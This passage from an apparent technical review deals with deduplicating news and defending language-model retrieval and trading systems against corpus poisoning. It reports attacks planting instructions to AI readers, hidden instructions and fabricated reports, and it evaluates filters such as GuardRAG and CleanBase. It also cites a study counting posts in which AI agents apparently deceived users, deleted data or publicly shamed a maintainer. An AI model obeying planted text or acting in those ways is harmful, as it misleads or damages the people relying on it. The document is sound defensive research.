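*Purity* counts reports instead of pairs. It is the share of reports that describe the most common event in their cluster, here five out of six. Putting every report in its own cluster would give a perfect purity of 1, so researchers combine it with *inverse purity*, the share of reports that are in the cluster with the most reports of their event. Inverse purity would be perfect if all reports were in one cluster.

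Two other common measures summarise both kinds of error in one number. The *adjusted Rand index* is based on pairs, and is about 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect one. *RETSim* (2023) reports that MinHash scored 0.783 on 27,210 historical news articles with 122,876 labelled duplicate pairs. *Normalized mutual information* measures how much a report's cluster reveals about its event. It tends to be high when there are many small clusters, even if they are wrong. Škvorc and colleagues used a version that corrects for this, and Zhang, Zou and Aw used the uncorrected one, so their respective scores of 0.838 and 90.8 are not comparable.

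The test also needs to measure whether a method groups reports by event. *TopicMerge* (2026) reports all of these measures except pairwise precision and recall, but its test collections contain 8,024 summaries of American bills sorted into 21 subjects and 15,242 Wikipedia articles sorted into 15. Good scores on these collections show that a method can find topics, but a cluster for "health" might contain hundreds of separate events.

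### Results on news

Hanley and Durumeric tested their embeddings with two clustering methods. For grouping articles about the same event, agglomerative clustering reached an F1 of 0.795, compared with 0.608 for BERTopic, a popular tool that uses density-based clustering (HDBSCAN). The scores were much closer for broad themes, at 0.849 and 0.819, which suggests that density-based clustering has more trouble with events than with themes. Tarekegn also got the best results from agglomerative clustering, but had no labels for the true events. That test measured whether clusters stayed stable when the data changed, so a method that made the same mistakes every time could still score well.

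Online assignment did far worse than offline clustering in the Slovene tests. Škvorc and colleagues scored 0.838 when they clustered the full articles all at once. Two online algorithms, which added articles in batches of ten, scored only 0.162 and 0.172. Combining them with BERTopic raised the scores to 0.398 and 0.355. The best online score, 0.569, came after a further step merged clusters with similar key terms. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the online methods, because the offline test left out single-article stories and used *k*-means, which needs the number of clusters in advance. A live system never has that number. Even so, a system that processes news as it arrives should probably revisit its clusters at the end of each day.

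Nakshatri and colleagues found that a method that makes fewer errors when grouping articles by event can leave many more articles ungrouped. In a sample of climate news they checked by hand, 72% of their method's assignments were correct, compared with 62% for HDBSCAN alone. But across all eleven subjects, their method assigned only 44% of articles to any event, while HDBSCAN assigned 82%. A second round raised their method's share to 57%. If a system treated every unassigned article as a new event, much of the double counting would return.

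### Counting incidents from 895 posts

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) gives a detailed example of the whole procedure. The researchers collected posts on X in which users showed an AI system apparently deceiving someone or acting against instructions. They scored the posts and kept the 895 with strong enough evidence. Many described the same incident as another post, so the researchers removed duplicates in three stages.

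| Stage | Rule for joining posts | Incidents left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 895 |
| 1. Similar wording | Average linkage, cosine similarity of at least 0.45 | 809 |
| 2. Same product and action | Posts within 60 days, average similarity of at least 0.15 | 690 |
| 3. Review | Individual inspection of groups with three or more posts | 698 |

The first stage turned a summary of each post into a list of numbers using TF-IDF, which counts words and short phrases and gives more weight to rare ones. This produces much lower similarity scores than most trained embedding models do, so a threshold of 0.45 is stricter here than it would be with those models.

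The second stage was meant to group posts that described the same incident in different words. It joined two clusters if they mentioned the same product and the same kind of action, such as "Claude" and "deleted data", and also met the limits on time and similarity. It made 119 merges. The first stage had used average linkage, which resists chaining, but the second stage allowed chains to form because the 60-day limit applied to each merge and not to the resulting group. One group contained six posts about Claude deleting data, written over 67 days by six users who each had a different problem.

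The stage-three review split that group into six incidents, which added five to the count. It also removed one by merging two groups about the same incident, in which an agent publicly shamed a software maintainer for rejecting its code. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call the review manual, but they list Claude Opus 4.6 as software for this step.

The last correction split five posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents, which raised the total by four to 698. This appears to be a mistake. According to the paper, two of the posts report the same database deletion, two are a post about a wiped codebase and its follow-up, and the fifth is a round-up of failures by several products. The count is therefore at least two too high.

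An error of two hardly affects a total of 698, and the researchers acknowledge that the true figure could be slightly higher or lower. They improved the method through spot checks but did not review groups of two posts, so the number of remaining errors is unknown. The largest set of duplicates, which was easy to find, consisted of 112 posts about an agent deleting a user's emails, an eighth of all posts before deduplication. Counting these as one incident removed 111 posts, more than half of the 197 removed in total.

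### Where to put the filter

As in TradingGroup, removing copies after ranking does not bring back the reports they displaced. Suppose a system retrieves the ten reports closest to a question about the Dresden factory. Eight are copies of the agency story, and the other two are statements from the fire service and the company. Grouping the copies leaves three reports. An analyst's estimate of how long repairs will take ranked forty-third, behind the remaining copies, so it never reaches the model.

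*The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* (2021) reports an extreme case from search research, in which 40 of the 47 documents relevant to one query in a standard test collection were near-copies of the same Wikipedia article. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) notes that removing near-copies from a list of 100 results can leave fewer than 100. It adds that removing near-copies from the whole collection before searching would give slightly different results, because some ranking methods depend on how common words are in the collection.

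Leaving out different reports can matter more than including copies. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on 1,900 questions about invented events, with up to five documents that each contained enough information to answer. Extra copies or paraphrases of one document did not significantly improve the answers. Documents of different kinds, such as a news story, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry, raised the share of correct answers by 17% to 47%. The study used single models, factual questions and documents that did not disagree, so the size of the effect in forecasting may be quite different.

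One remedy is to keep retrieving until the system has ten different clusters. Doubling the number of results to twenty would not be enough in the Dresden example, since the next ten could all be printings too. The other remedy is to group reports as they enter the store, before any search. *Cross-Attention Calibrated Deduplication for Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* (2026) describes a method that checks each new passage against the stored ones and is designed to keep a passage that only shares a topic with an earlier one.

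Grouping reports as they enter the store also helps when several agents search it. If each agent filters only its own results, ten agents can each keep a different printing of the fire story, and the aggregator will receive what look like ten sources. Cluster labels assigned on entry let the aggregator detect that all ten agents used the same story.

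## How much a cluster of reports should count

Once a system has put forty reports of the Dresden fire into one cluster, it has to decide how much weight to give the cluster. It can count the cluster as forty reports, as one, or as something in between.

How much a cluster of reports should count depends on how the reports came about. In the earlier example, five reports from the clean rooms raised the probability of a month-long shutdown from 10% to about 96% if all five were independent, to 75% if two were copies, and to 25% if four were copies.

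A rule with diminishing returns gives each further report less weight than the last. Suppose a rule multiplies the first report's effect on the logarithm of the odds by 1 + (ln w)/4, where w is the number of reports and ln is the natural logarithm. Five reports then give a probability of 34%, which is 9 percentage points too high if four of them are copies and 62 points too low if they come from five independent witnesses. The rule limits the error from copies, but it also discards most of the evidence that independent witnesses add. No function of the count can be right in both cases, because the count is five in both.

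### Counting every report

NTS-CoT, the timeline system by Lyu and colleagues, counts size in full. It picks the most important dates in a news topic and writes a summary for each. Every date gets a score:

score = α × mentions + (1 − α) × cluster size

The mentions come from a graph in which each article links its publication date to that same date and to the dates it mentions. The weight α sets the balance between the two parts. The researchers treat a larger cluster as a sign of "greater event prominence".

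If forty newspapers print the fire story the next morning and each gives the date of the fire, that date gets at least 40 mentions and a cluster of 40. It therefore scores at least 40 whatever the value of α. A date on which one newspaper broke an exclusive story might score 1 or 2. Copies raise both parts of the score, so changing α does little to reduce their influence.

This is reasonable for a timeline. Forty editors thought the fire worth printing, which shows it was prominent even if none of them sent a reporter. But prominence is poor evidence of truth. A risk monitor that used this score would rank a widely reprinted rumour above a well-documented chemical leak that only one local paper had covered.

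### Diminishing returns in a trading system

The trading system in *Track or Follow?* uses the logarithm from the example above. Each week it gives every company a news score, which it builds up from clusters of reports:

news score = clip₃ ( sum over clusters of clip₁.₅ ( ρ × v × m × d × (1 − u/2) × (1 + (ln w)/4) ) )

Here clip₁.₅ limits a value to between −1.5 and 1.5, and clip₃ limits it to between −3 and 3. A language model supplies most of the terms by answering fixed questions about each item.

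| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | Weight for promotional content, which falls to 0.25 if the model calls an item promotional |
| v | Novelty, which falls towards 0 if the cluster repeats an event from earlier weeks |
| m | Importance |
| d | Expected effect on the company's business, negative if harmful and positive if helpful |
| u | Probability that the event is unconfirmed |
| w | "Width" of the cluster |

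If w is the number of reports and the other terms multiply to 0.6, a single report contributes 0.60 to the score. The table also shows a stronger story, whose other terms multiply to 0.9.

| Reports in the cluster | Multiplier | Other terms 0.6 | Other terms 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 0.95 | 1.42 |
| 40 | 1.92 | 1.15 | 1.73, cut to 1.50 |

Forty reports therefore count slightly less than twice as much as one. The stronger story reaches the cap with its fifteenth report, after which more copies add nothing. The weaker story would need more than 400 reports to reach the cap, but the system reads at most 40 items per company each week.

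Repetition can still offset other safeguards in the formula. A story that the model rates as certainly unconfirmed loses half its weight, but forty reports multiply the remaining weight by 1.92, which restores nearly all of the original.

The paper says the logarithm rewards corroboration but does not define "width", which could mean the number of items in a cluster, the number of different authors, or something else. It can hardly mean the number of independent newsrooms, because all the news came from one newswire, Benzinga. Even different authors may share a source. The researchers matched 2,709 items about company earnings to the companies' own filings and found that 72% appeared after the filing, a median of 32 minutes later. Ten such items may all retell one document, and the formula would still give them 58% more weight than a single item.

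The system groups items by their headlines, without embeddings. It first drops items with identical headlines, and later joins items about the same type of event if the Jaccard similarity of the words in their headlines is at least 0.30. "Fire halts Dresden chip plant" and "Blaze stops production at chip factory in Dresden" share two of their eleven distinct words, or 18%, so the system would treat them as two events.

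A false split of this kind adds more to the total than a few extra copies do. At 0.60 each, the two Dresden stories contribute 1.20 as separate clusters but only 0.70 as one cluster of two. Forty reports contribute 1.15 in one cluster and 2.10 if the system splits them into two clusters of twenty. An attacker gains even more by inventing several events. Five single reports of different events, each worth 0.60, add up to 3.0, which is the limit for the whole company.

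The novelty term discounts claims that return week after week. The system compares each cluster with up to five stored events from the previous eight weeks, and the model estimates the probability that the cluster repeats each one. Novelty, v, is 1 minus the highest of these probabilities. If the model is 80% sure that this week's fire story repeats last week's, v is 0.2 and a contribution of 0.60 falls to 0.12. The discount depends on the model recognising the repetition. Because the store holds only events from earlier weeks, the novelty term would not catch the repetition if the headline rule split one of this week's stories into two clusters.

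### A limit on what news can do

The weighting formula can fail in all these ways, so the researchers also limited how far the news can change the portfolio. The system holds shares in about 20 of the 100 most traded companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Prices, company accounts and economic data produce a trusted score for each company. A statistical model then turns the news into a second score, and the program adds the two:

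decision score = trusted score + text score, with the text score cut off at ±κ

The limit κ is twice the standard deviation of the trusted scores across companies. Planted news can shift a company's decision score by at most 2κ, the full width of the permitted range.

News can bring a company into the portfolio only if its trusted score ranks it among the first 30. News can't raise a holding above the size the trusted data allow. It can remove a company in the trusted top ten only if two different authors report a serious problem and trusted data support them, through either a grave regulatory filing or an abnormal fall in the share price.

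The trusted ranking does not use text, so an attack on text cannot change it. The program fills every place from the first 30 companies in that ranking, so no planted story can bring in a company from outside them. The same proof holds for any model, any number of copies and any mistake in clustering. The researchers replaced the model's answers with the worst possible ones and found no violation in 8,912 checks.

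The proof assumes that the attacker controls text but not prices. A false report that also fooled human traders could push the share price down and so supply the supporting evidence that the rule requires. The bound also depends on starting from a good trusted score. A forecasting system could similarly limit how far open-web reports can shift a probability based on official data, but many forecasting questions have little such data.

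### What the attacks achieved

The researchers attacked their own system with planted news about companies that were close to being chosen. An attack succeeded if it brought the company into the portfolio. The last column gives the success rate without two safeguards, in which the model checks whether an item is promotional and whether it contains instructions for an automated reader.

| Planted text | Success rate | Without the safeguards |
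|---|---|---|
| Instruction to AI readers | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| Hidden instruction | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Item that labels itself good news | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Stock promotion | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Fabricated fact written as a report | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Planted press release | 31.5% | 37.4% |

The safeguards stopped the planted instructions but had no effect on fabricated facts, which contain nothing for them to detect. All the attacks stayed within the proved bound, so a successful attack only moved a company that already ranked near the top on trusted data.

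Attacks meant to push a company out succeeded more often. The researchers planted two items reporting an invented serious problem, under either one author's name or two, and the system removed or halved the holding in 57% of cases. It never removed a company in the trusted top ten without supporting evidence, but it halved 74% of the 290 such holdings. Clustering offers no protection here because the system acts on the single most alarming item about a company, so one planted report is enough to halve a holding.

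The tests provide little evidence about the weighting of copies, because they compare kinds of text and do not vary how many reports carry a claim in one week. One attack planted the same claim in three consecutive weeks, which should have triggered the novelty discount. It is unclear whether the discount helped, because there were only 27 cases and the 95% interval for the attack's success rate runs from 11% to 42%.

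Reading each item separately made the system easier to manipulate than giving the model all of a company's news at once, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Across all the attacks meant to bring a company in, the success rate was 10.5% with separate reading and 0.1% with combined reading.

That gap does not show that combined reading is safer, because good news, planted or real, could hardly ever help a company under it. The statistical model learned from past weeks how much weight to give each kind of reading, and it gave the combined reading a positive weight in only 1% of weeks. When the researchers reversed the sign of that weight, attacks on the combined reading succeeded 21.9% of the time.

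Reading each item separately made attacks easier to investigate. The system records how much each item contributed to a decision, and the planted item ranked first in 88% of the successful attacks.

### Detecting which sources copy

Estimating which reports are independent would give a better weight than any function of the cluster's size. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) describes a way to do this for databases that give conflicting facts. The method works on sources that each make many claims, and it relies on the observation that shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct claims.

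Suppose each source is wrong 20% of the time and each question has 100 equally likely wrong answers. Two independent sources are both right 64% of the time and give the same wrong answer once in 2,500 questions (0.2²/100). If one source copies 80% of its answers from the other, both are right about 77% of the time and give the same wrong answer about 16% of the time. A shared correct answer is therefore only 1.2 times as likely under copying as under independence, while a shared mistake is 400 times as likely. Disagreement is five times as likely under independence as under copying.

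If forty newspapers report a fire at a Dresden plant and all misspell the plant manager's name in the same way, the misspelling is strong evidence that the reports share a source, even if their wording differs.

Identifying mistakes requires knowing the true answers, which in turn requires knowing which sources copied. Dong and colleagues' program therefore estimates the probability of copying for each pair of sources, takes a vote that discounts likely copiers, uses the winning answers to revise the copying estimates, and repeats until the answers stop changing. The discount has to apply from the first round. Otherwise, an answer that many sources copied wins the first vote, and the program treats it as true and misses the copying.

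Each source's vote is weighted by the probability that it answered independently. Suppose three sources agree, each pair has a 40% probability of being linked by copying, and a copier copies 80% of its answers. The first source counts as 1 vote, the second as 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the third as 0.68 × 0.68 = 0.46. The total of 2.14 is an approximation, close to the 2.08 obtained by working through every possible pattern of copying.

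The researchers tested the method on 24,364 listings of computer-science books from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about a book's authors. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A plain vote got 71% right, and adding copy detection raised this to 83%. A vote that gave more weight to accurate stores got 79% right without copy detection and 87% with it. In simulations with many copiers, weighting by accuracy without copy detection did worse than a plain vote, because the copiers agreed with one another and so appeared accurate.

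Dong and colleagues also simulated deliberate falsification. Against 25 honest sources, 1,000 exact copies of a false source could not change one answer. But six false sources were enough when they copied only half of their answers and filled in the rest at random, because they then looked independent. Four were enough if the source they copied was correct on every other answer. This last attack is hard to scale, since falsifying five answers took more than 700 sources.

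A news aggregator could use this method on outlets it has followed for months. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues give a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines as examples of false reports that spread across many sources. An aggregator that recorded which outlets repeated such errors would learn which of them tend to copy. It would have almost nothing to compare for a new website with three articles.

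### Counting names

Counting different authors or outlets is much simpler, and it treats honest reprints as one source if they keep the news agency's byline. The two-author rule in *Track or Follow?* is such a count. However, the attacker in that paper can publish under any name, and so can easily supply a second one. The rule's protection for top-ranked companies then comes from the filing or price fall that it also requires.

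Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a *Sybil attack*, a term from Douceur's paper *The Sybil Attack*. Some computer networks guard against faulty or hostile members by storing data or repeating work on several machines. This protection fails if those machines are really one machine using different names. Douceur shows that such attacks are always possible unless a central authority certifies identities or unrealistic conditions hold, such as all participants having similar computing resources.

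The network has the same problem as an aggregator that counts outlets, and names to publish under are cheap. In a plain count of accounts, the $14 purchase by Liu and colleagues could have counted as several sources.

An aggregator can act as its own central authority by counting only news organisations it has checked. This makes false identities harder to use, but gives no weight to a resident who posts a genuine photograph of smoke from a fire. The list also doesn't show that reports are independent, because forty real newspapers can all print the same news agency story. A count of sources therefore needs separate checks on who each source is and where its information came from.

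### Answering from each document separately

Another approach limits each document's influence without tracing its source. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a method for question-answering systems in which a model answers the question separately for each retrieved passage, and the system then combines the answers by vote. A hostile passage can corrupt the answer based on it but cannot affect how the model reads the other passages.

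For multiple-choice questions, hostile passages cannot change the result of the vote if the winner's lead among the honest passages is larger than the number of hostile ones. Suppose a system retrieves ten passages, one of them hostile, and the nine honest ones support "shut" over "open" by 6 votes to 3. The hostile passage can add only one vote for "open", so "shut" wins whatever that passage contains. If three of the ten were hostile and the seven honest ones split 5 to 2, the lead of 3 would not be enough, because the hostile passages could force a tie.

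Free-text answers are harder to count because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. It then asks the model to answer the question using only the common keywords. In the tests on short answers, a keyword had to appear in three answers or a fifth of them, whichever was lower, so the threshold for ten answers was two. An invented name can meet that threshold if two hostile passages contain it, but not if only one does.

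With small models from 2023 and one hostile passage among ten, RobustRAG guaranteed a correct answer to between 69% and 71% of multiple-choice questions and between 26% and 38% of short-answer questions. These figures hold even if the attacker knows the defence in full. They fall as the number of hostile passages rises, and with five hostile passages out of ten the guaranteed accuracy on short answers is zero. In practice, the defence did better than its guarantee. In one test with a planted false passage, an undefended model gave the attacker's answer 80% of the time, compared with 11% or 15% with the two versions of RobustRAG.

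*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vote with a search for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. A model again answers from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. Suppose that among five documents, documents 1, 2 and 3 are consistent, and so are 1, 2 and 5. The sets are equally large, so the program picks the one with the higher-ranked documents, 1, 2 and 3. The first model writes the final answer from those three.

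If the contradiction checker never errs, this method keeps exactly the honest documents as long as hostile ones make up less than half. With an imperfect checker, the proof allows at most one fifth to be hostile, and the guarantee holds only with high probability, which grows with the number of documents. For ten documents, two of them hostile, the proof also requires that the checker report a false contradiction between two honest answers at most about 6% of the time. The researchers' checker was 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. Neither test measures exactly what the proof requires, so it is uncertain whether the guarantee applies in practice.

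The method performed well against a single hostile document containing a hidden instruction. With GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, it answered 76% of one set of questions correctly with no attack and 70% when the top-ranked document was hostile. Without a defence, the model's accuracy fell from 77% to 49%. The paper reports similar trends for planted false facts.

For longer lists, Shen and colleagues repeatedly draw small samples that favour high-ranked documents, then look for agreement among the answers from those samples. In one test the defence still performed reasonably well when 20 of 50 documents were hostile. But the hostile documents held the bottom 20 places, which together have less than 4% of the chance of selection under the weights the researchers describe. The test shows that the method can ignore low-ranked documents, but it provides little evidence of how the method would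 perform against an attacker whose pages rank well.

Shen and colleagues trust search rankings, arguing that search engines have spent more than two decades learning to resist manipulation, so a high rank is hard to fake. Xiang and colleagues treat rankings and dates as open to manipulation and leave them out. Liu and colleagues' results support caution, since articles they planted on popular sites where anyone could post appeared in AI search answers.

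Both defences assume that hostile documents are a minority, and both count documents regardless of where they came from. Forty copies of one false report among fifty documents would win the vote and also form the largest consistent set. Removing copies first helps against this attack, but it can turn an honest majority into a minority. Suppose five newspapers reprint an agency report that work at the Dresden factory has resumed, and an attacker publishes two differently worded reports that it has not. The honest side leads 5 to 2. If the system merges the reprints but counts the attacker's two reports separately, the attacker leads 2 to 1.

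Contradiction is also a weaker signal in forecasting than in answering factual questions. A planted report that the factory's main customer has cancelled an order need not conflict with any report about the fire, so the contradiction checker would keep it and the forecast could change. A vote among forecasts based on one report each would limit the damage, but the system would lose conclusions that depend on combining several reports. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage could answer.

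*Track or Follow?* found that replacing the average of the item-by-item judgments with a majority vote lowered the attack success rate in the trading system by 6.4 percentage points.

### Tests with deduplication switched off

The most direct way to measure the value of deduplication would be to run one aggregating system twice on the same reports, once with grouping and once without. Few researchers seem to have done this.

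*Track or Follow?* partly tests whether discounting repeated claims helps. The researchers switched off the store of past events, which removes the discount for claims repeated across weeks but leaves the headline clustering in place. They measured how well the system's ranking of companies matched the following week's returns, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Over 113 weeks, the store changed this measure by 0.0005, with a 95% interval from −0.0036 to 0.0046. However, the test could not have shown much benefit, because the full system scored −0.024, which is not distinguishable from zero. It showed no measurable ability to predict returns that double counting could have reduced.

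TradingGroup removes similar news before scoring sentiment, and its test data would have the same weakness. Tian and colleagues tested the system on five shares over 127 trading days. The data contained no news for Netflix or Coinbase, and news on only 22 days for Amazon.

The bookstore experiment remains the clearest comparison. Adding copy detection to a plain vote produced a gain of 12 percentage points. The experiment used author lists that the researchers could check against book covers, and the copying was presumably honest.

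## Removing tight clusters as suspected poisoning

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both work only if most of the documents are honest. Several other filters use the same kind of embeddings as deduplication to measure how close together the documents are, and delete a tight cluster because it looks planned. Deduplication would reduce forty printings of the fire story to one, which the model could still read, whereas deleting the cluster would remove the claim entirely.

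The earlier example of five reports from the clean rooms, with a starting probability of 10% for a month-long shutdown, shows the harm each choice can cause.

| Origin of the five reports | Correct probability | Count all five | Collapse to one | Delete all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent witnesses | 96% | 96% | 25% | 10% |
| One report and four reprints | 25% | 96% | 25% | 10% |
| Five planted reports | 10% | 96% | 25% | 10% |

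Each method is right in only one case. The last row assumes that a planted report is no evidence about the factory either way. Deleting five honest witnesses' reports causes an error of 86 percentage points, the same as believing five planted reports. A filter that deletes clusters therefore needs good grounds for treating them as planted.

### Why planted texts lie close together

*Corpus poisoning* means adding documents to a collection so that a system that retrieves them gives the attacker's chosen answer. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) divides a planted document into a part that makes the search fetch it for a particular question and a part that leads the model to the wrong answer. An attacker who plants five documents for one question therefore writes five texts that resemble the same question and make the same claim.

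Resemblance to the question already limits how far apart the texts can be. If two documents each have a cosine similarity of *c* to the question, their similarity to each other is at least

2c² − 1

This is 0.62 when *c* is 0.9, but only 0.28 when *c* is 0.8. Relevance alone therefore guarantees little closeness, and most of it has to come from the common claim and the way the attacker produces the texts. In PoisonedRAG, the standard attack in this research, one language model writes all the texts for a question, with only its randomness setting changed.

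In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured the distances between documents in 900 poisoned searches, covering three attacks on three document collections. In 896 of the searches, the planted documents were on average closer to one another than to the honest ones. For the basic PoisonedRAG attack on one collection, the average distances correspond to a cosine similarity of about 0.94 between two planted documents and 0.79 between two honest ones.

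A few planted texts can dominate what a model reads even if they are a tiny part of the collection. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2026) planted three passages per question in a system that gives its model five. At least one planted passage reached the model in 94.1% of cases, and all three did in 52.9%. Li, Guo and Xu also point out that honest passages about one event can be as relevant and as similar to each other as planted ones. They call this "benign co-relevance", and forty printings of the fire story would be an example.

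### How GuardRAG chooses a cluster

GuardRAG runs after the search and before the model answers. In the tests, a plain system fetches five documents and GuardRAG fetches ten. If two of the ten have a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more, GuardRAG keeps only the one that ranked higher in the search. This removes extra copies of a text, but the remaining copy still makes the same claim. Planted texts with varied wording usually score below 0.98, so this step doesn't remove them.

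The next step groups the remaining documents. GuardRAG scales every embedding to length 1 and measures the straight-line distance between them:

distance = √(2 − 2 × cosine similarity)

For each document, GuardRAG finds the distance to its nearest neighbour (a similarity of 0.98 is a distance of 0.2). It then sorts these distances and finds the largest jump between consecutive values. Planted documents tend to have much closer neighbours than honest ones, so the jump should separate the two groups. GuardRAG uses the midpoint of the jump as the clustering threshold for that question.

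One test question asked what title a football statistics body had given the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel in 1992. Five of the ten retrieved documents were planted and said "World's Best Defender", while the correct answer was "World's Best Goalkeeper". The sorted distances were:

0.319, 0.319, 0.324, 0.338, 0.362, 0.611, 0.612, 0.735, 0.800, 0.951

The largest jump was from 0.362 to 0.611, so the threshold was 0.486. Average linkage then put the five planted documents in one cluster and each of the other documents in its own cluster.

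Any such list has a largest jump, even if nobody has attacked the search. GuardRAG therefore forms no clusters and deletes nothing further if the midpoint is above 0.702. Jiao and colleagues derived this limit from honest documents retrieved for 300 separate questions. The average distance between two documents from the same search was 0.877, and they set the limit at 80% of that.

Finally, GuardRAG scores every cluster of three or more documents and deletes the one with the highest score:

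suspicion = cos(q, μ) × ln(n + 1) × 1 / (σ + ε)

Here *q* is the embedding of the question, μ is the centre of the cluster, *n* is the number of documents in it, and σ is their average distance from the centre. The constant ε prevents division by zero. A cluster scores highly if it is relevant to the question, large and compact.

Suppose a search about the Dresden factory returns five planted reports and three honest ones, which form two clusters, along with two unrelated documents.

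| Cluster | Relevance | Documents | Average distance from centre | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0.90 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.90 × 1.79 / 0.20 = 8.1 |
| Honest | 0.85 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.85 × 1.39 / 0.40 = 2.9 |

GuardRAG deletes the planted cluster and passes the other five documents to the model. In this example, the difference in compactness doubles the planted cluster's score relative to the honest cluster's, while the differences in size and relevance add only 29% and 6%.

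GuardRAG doesn't require a minimum score to delete a cluster. If the three honest reports formed the only cluster, GuardRAG would delete them with a score of 2.9. It uses the score to choose between clusters, not to decide whether an attack has happened. Only the distance limit and the minimum of three documents protect a cluster of honest reports from deletion.

### GuardRAG against fixed attacks

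Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG on factual questions answered by a single model. Tests of the related filters CleanBase, TrustRAG, SeCon-RAG and CoordGuard used the same setup, so none of them shows what would happen to a forecast that several agents make together. The attacks were also *fixed*, meaning the attacker did not adjust the texts to get past the filter.

The researchers took 100 questions from each of three standard sets, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, which use Wikipedia articles, and MS MARCO, which uses web pages. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker's phrase appeared anywhere in the answer, so an answer that mentioned the false claim to reject it would also have counted.

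GuardRAG put all the planted documents in one cluster in 862 of the 900 searches. The 38 exceptions all involved PoisonedRAG, and 18 of them came from its stronger version on MS MARCO. That version swaps individual words to bring each text closer to the question, which makes the texts less alike. The third attack, POISONCRAFT, builds its texts from a fixed template, and GuardRAG always put them in one cluster. That result is little evidence of how well GuardRAG would cluster a campaign whose articles differ in style.

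The researchers tested parts of GuardRAG separately to find out which steps mattered. They used the older open model Llama-2-13B and questions from HotpotQA, with three planted documents per question.

| Setup | Attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five documents, no filter | 76% | 22% |
| Ten documents, no filter | 74% | 26% |
| Five documents, clustering and deletion | 8% | 60% |
| Ten documents, full GuardRAG | 3% | 86% |

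Fetching more documents did almost nothing to stop the attack, but it left the model with more material after the deletion. When three of five documents are planted, a perfect filter leaves only two, and those may not contain the answer. When ten are fetched and three are planted, seven remain. Accuracy rose from 60% to 86% with the larger set.

The researchers also gave GuardRAG and three other defences the same ten documents per question. InstructRAG, one of the three, has the model write its reasons for using or ignoring documents. The table shows attack success averaged over the three question sets.

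| Defence | GPT-4o, 3 planted | GPT-4o, 5 planted | Llama-2-13B, 3 planted | Llama-2-13B, 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 31% | 71% | 81% |
| RobustRAG | 27% | 33% | 28% | 70% |
| InstructRAG | 24% | 84% | 38% | 80% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 17% | 41% | 15% | 40% |
| GuardRAG | 6% | 3% | 6% | 5% |

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG got worse when the number of planted documents rose from three to five, because half of the ten documents were then hostile. With five planted documents, GPT-4o did better with no defence than with ReliabilityRAG or InstructRAG. GuardRAG did not get worse, since a larger planted cluster is easier to find. But because it relies on finding clusters, it has little to detect when an attacker plants only one or two documents.

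Setting the threshold separately for each question also helped. On MS MARCO with five planted documents, a fixed distance of 0.4 removed 18% of the planted documents and 7% of the honest ones. A fixed distance of 0.6 removed 83% and 24%. GuardRAG's per-question threshold removed 95% and 10%.

Removing any passages can reduce the amount of planted text a model reads, so some of a filter's benefit might come from how many passages it removes. Li and colleagues tested this with their own filter, CoordGuard, which scores clusters by similarity, relevance and size. Among questions for which at least one planted passage had reached the model, the attack succeeded 57.6% of the time without a filter and 16.7% with CoordGuard. Removing the same number of passages at random lowered the rate only to 48%, so most of the gain came from choosing the right passages.

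### CleanBase and the whole collection

GuardRAG must run again for every question. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches the whole collection for tight clusters before users ask any questions, and deletes them. This works even if the defender doesn't know which questions the attacker has chosen.

CleanBase first builds a graph, a network in which each document is a point. It links two documents if either is among the ten most similar to the other. Such links exist everywhere, because even an unusual document has ten nearest neighbours. The program therefore samples half of the links, calculates the mean and standard deviation of their similarities, and keeps only links above

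threshold = mean + 2.5 × standard deviation

If the mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.08, the threshold is 0.90. CleanBase then looks for *cliques*, groups of at least three documents that are all linked to one another, and deletes every document in them. Suppose the similarity is 0.93 between reports A and B and 0.92 between B and C. If the similarity between A and C is 0.91, the three form a clique and CleanBase deletes them. If it is only 0.85, CleanBase keeps all three. Requiring a link between every pair prevents the chaining that single linkage allows.

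CleanBase needs both the threshold and the nearest-neighbour graph. Without the threshold, it flagged 99.5% of the honest documents in the Natural Questions collection. Without the graph, it flagged about 26% of a collection of financial texts, compared with 0.8% for the full method.

Jin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the share of honest documents that CleanBase wrongly flags:

1 − (1 − p)^(k(k − 1)/2) + e^λ (k − 1) λ + C(N − 1, k) p^k + terms of order p²

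In this formula, *p* is the probability that two documents not planted for the same target pass the threshold, *k* is the number of neighbours, *N* is the number of documents, and λ is *p* times the number of planted documents. C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* documents from the other *N* − 1. In the first part of the formula, ten neighbours form 45 pairs, and a link between any pair would complete a clique of three.

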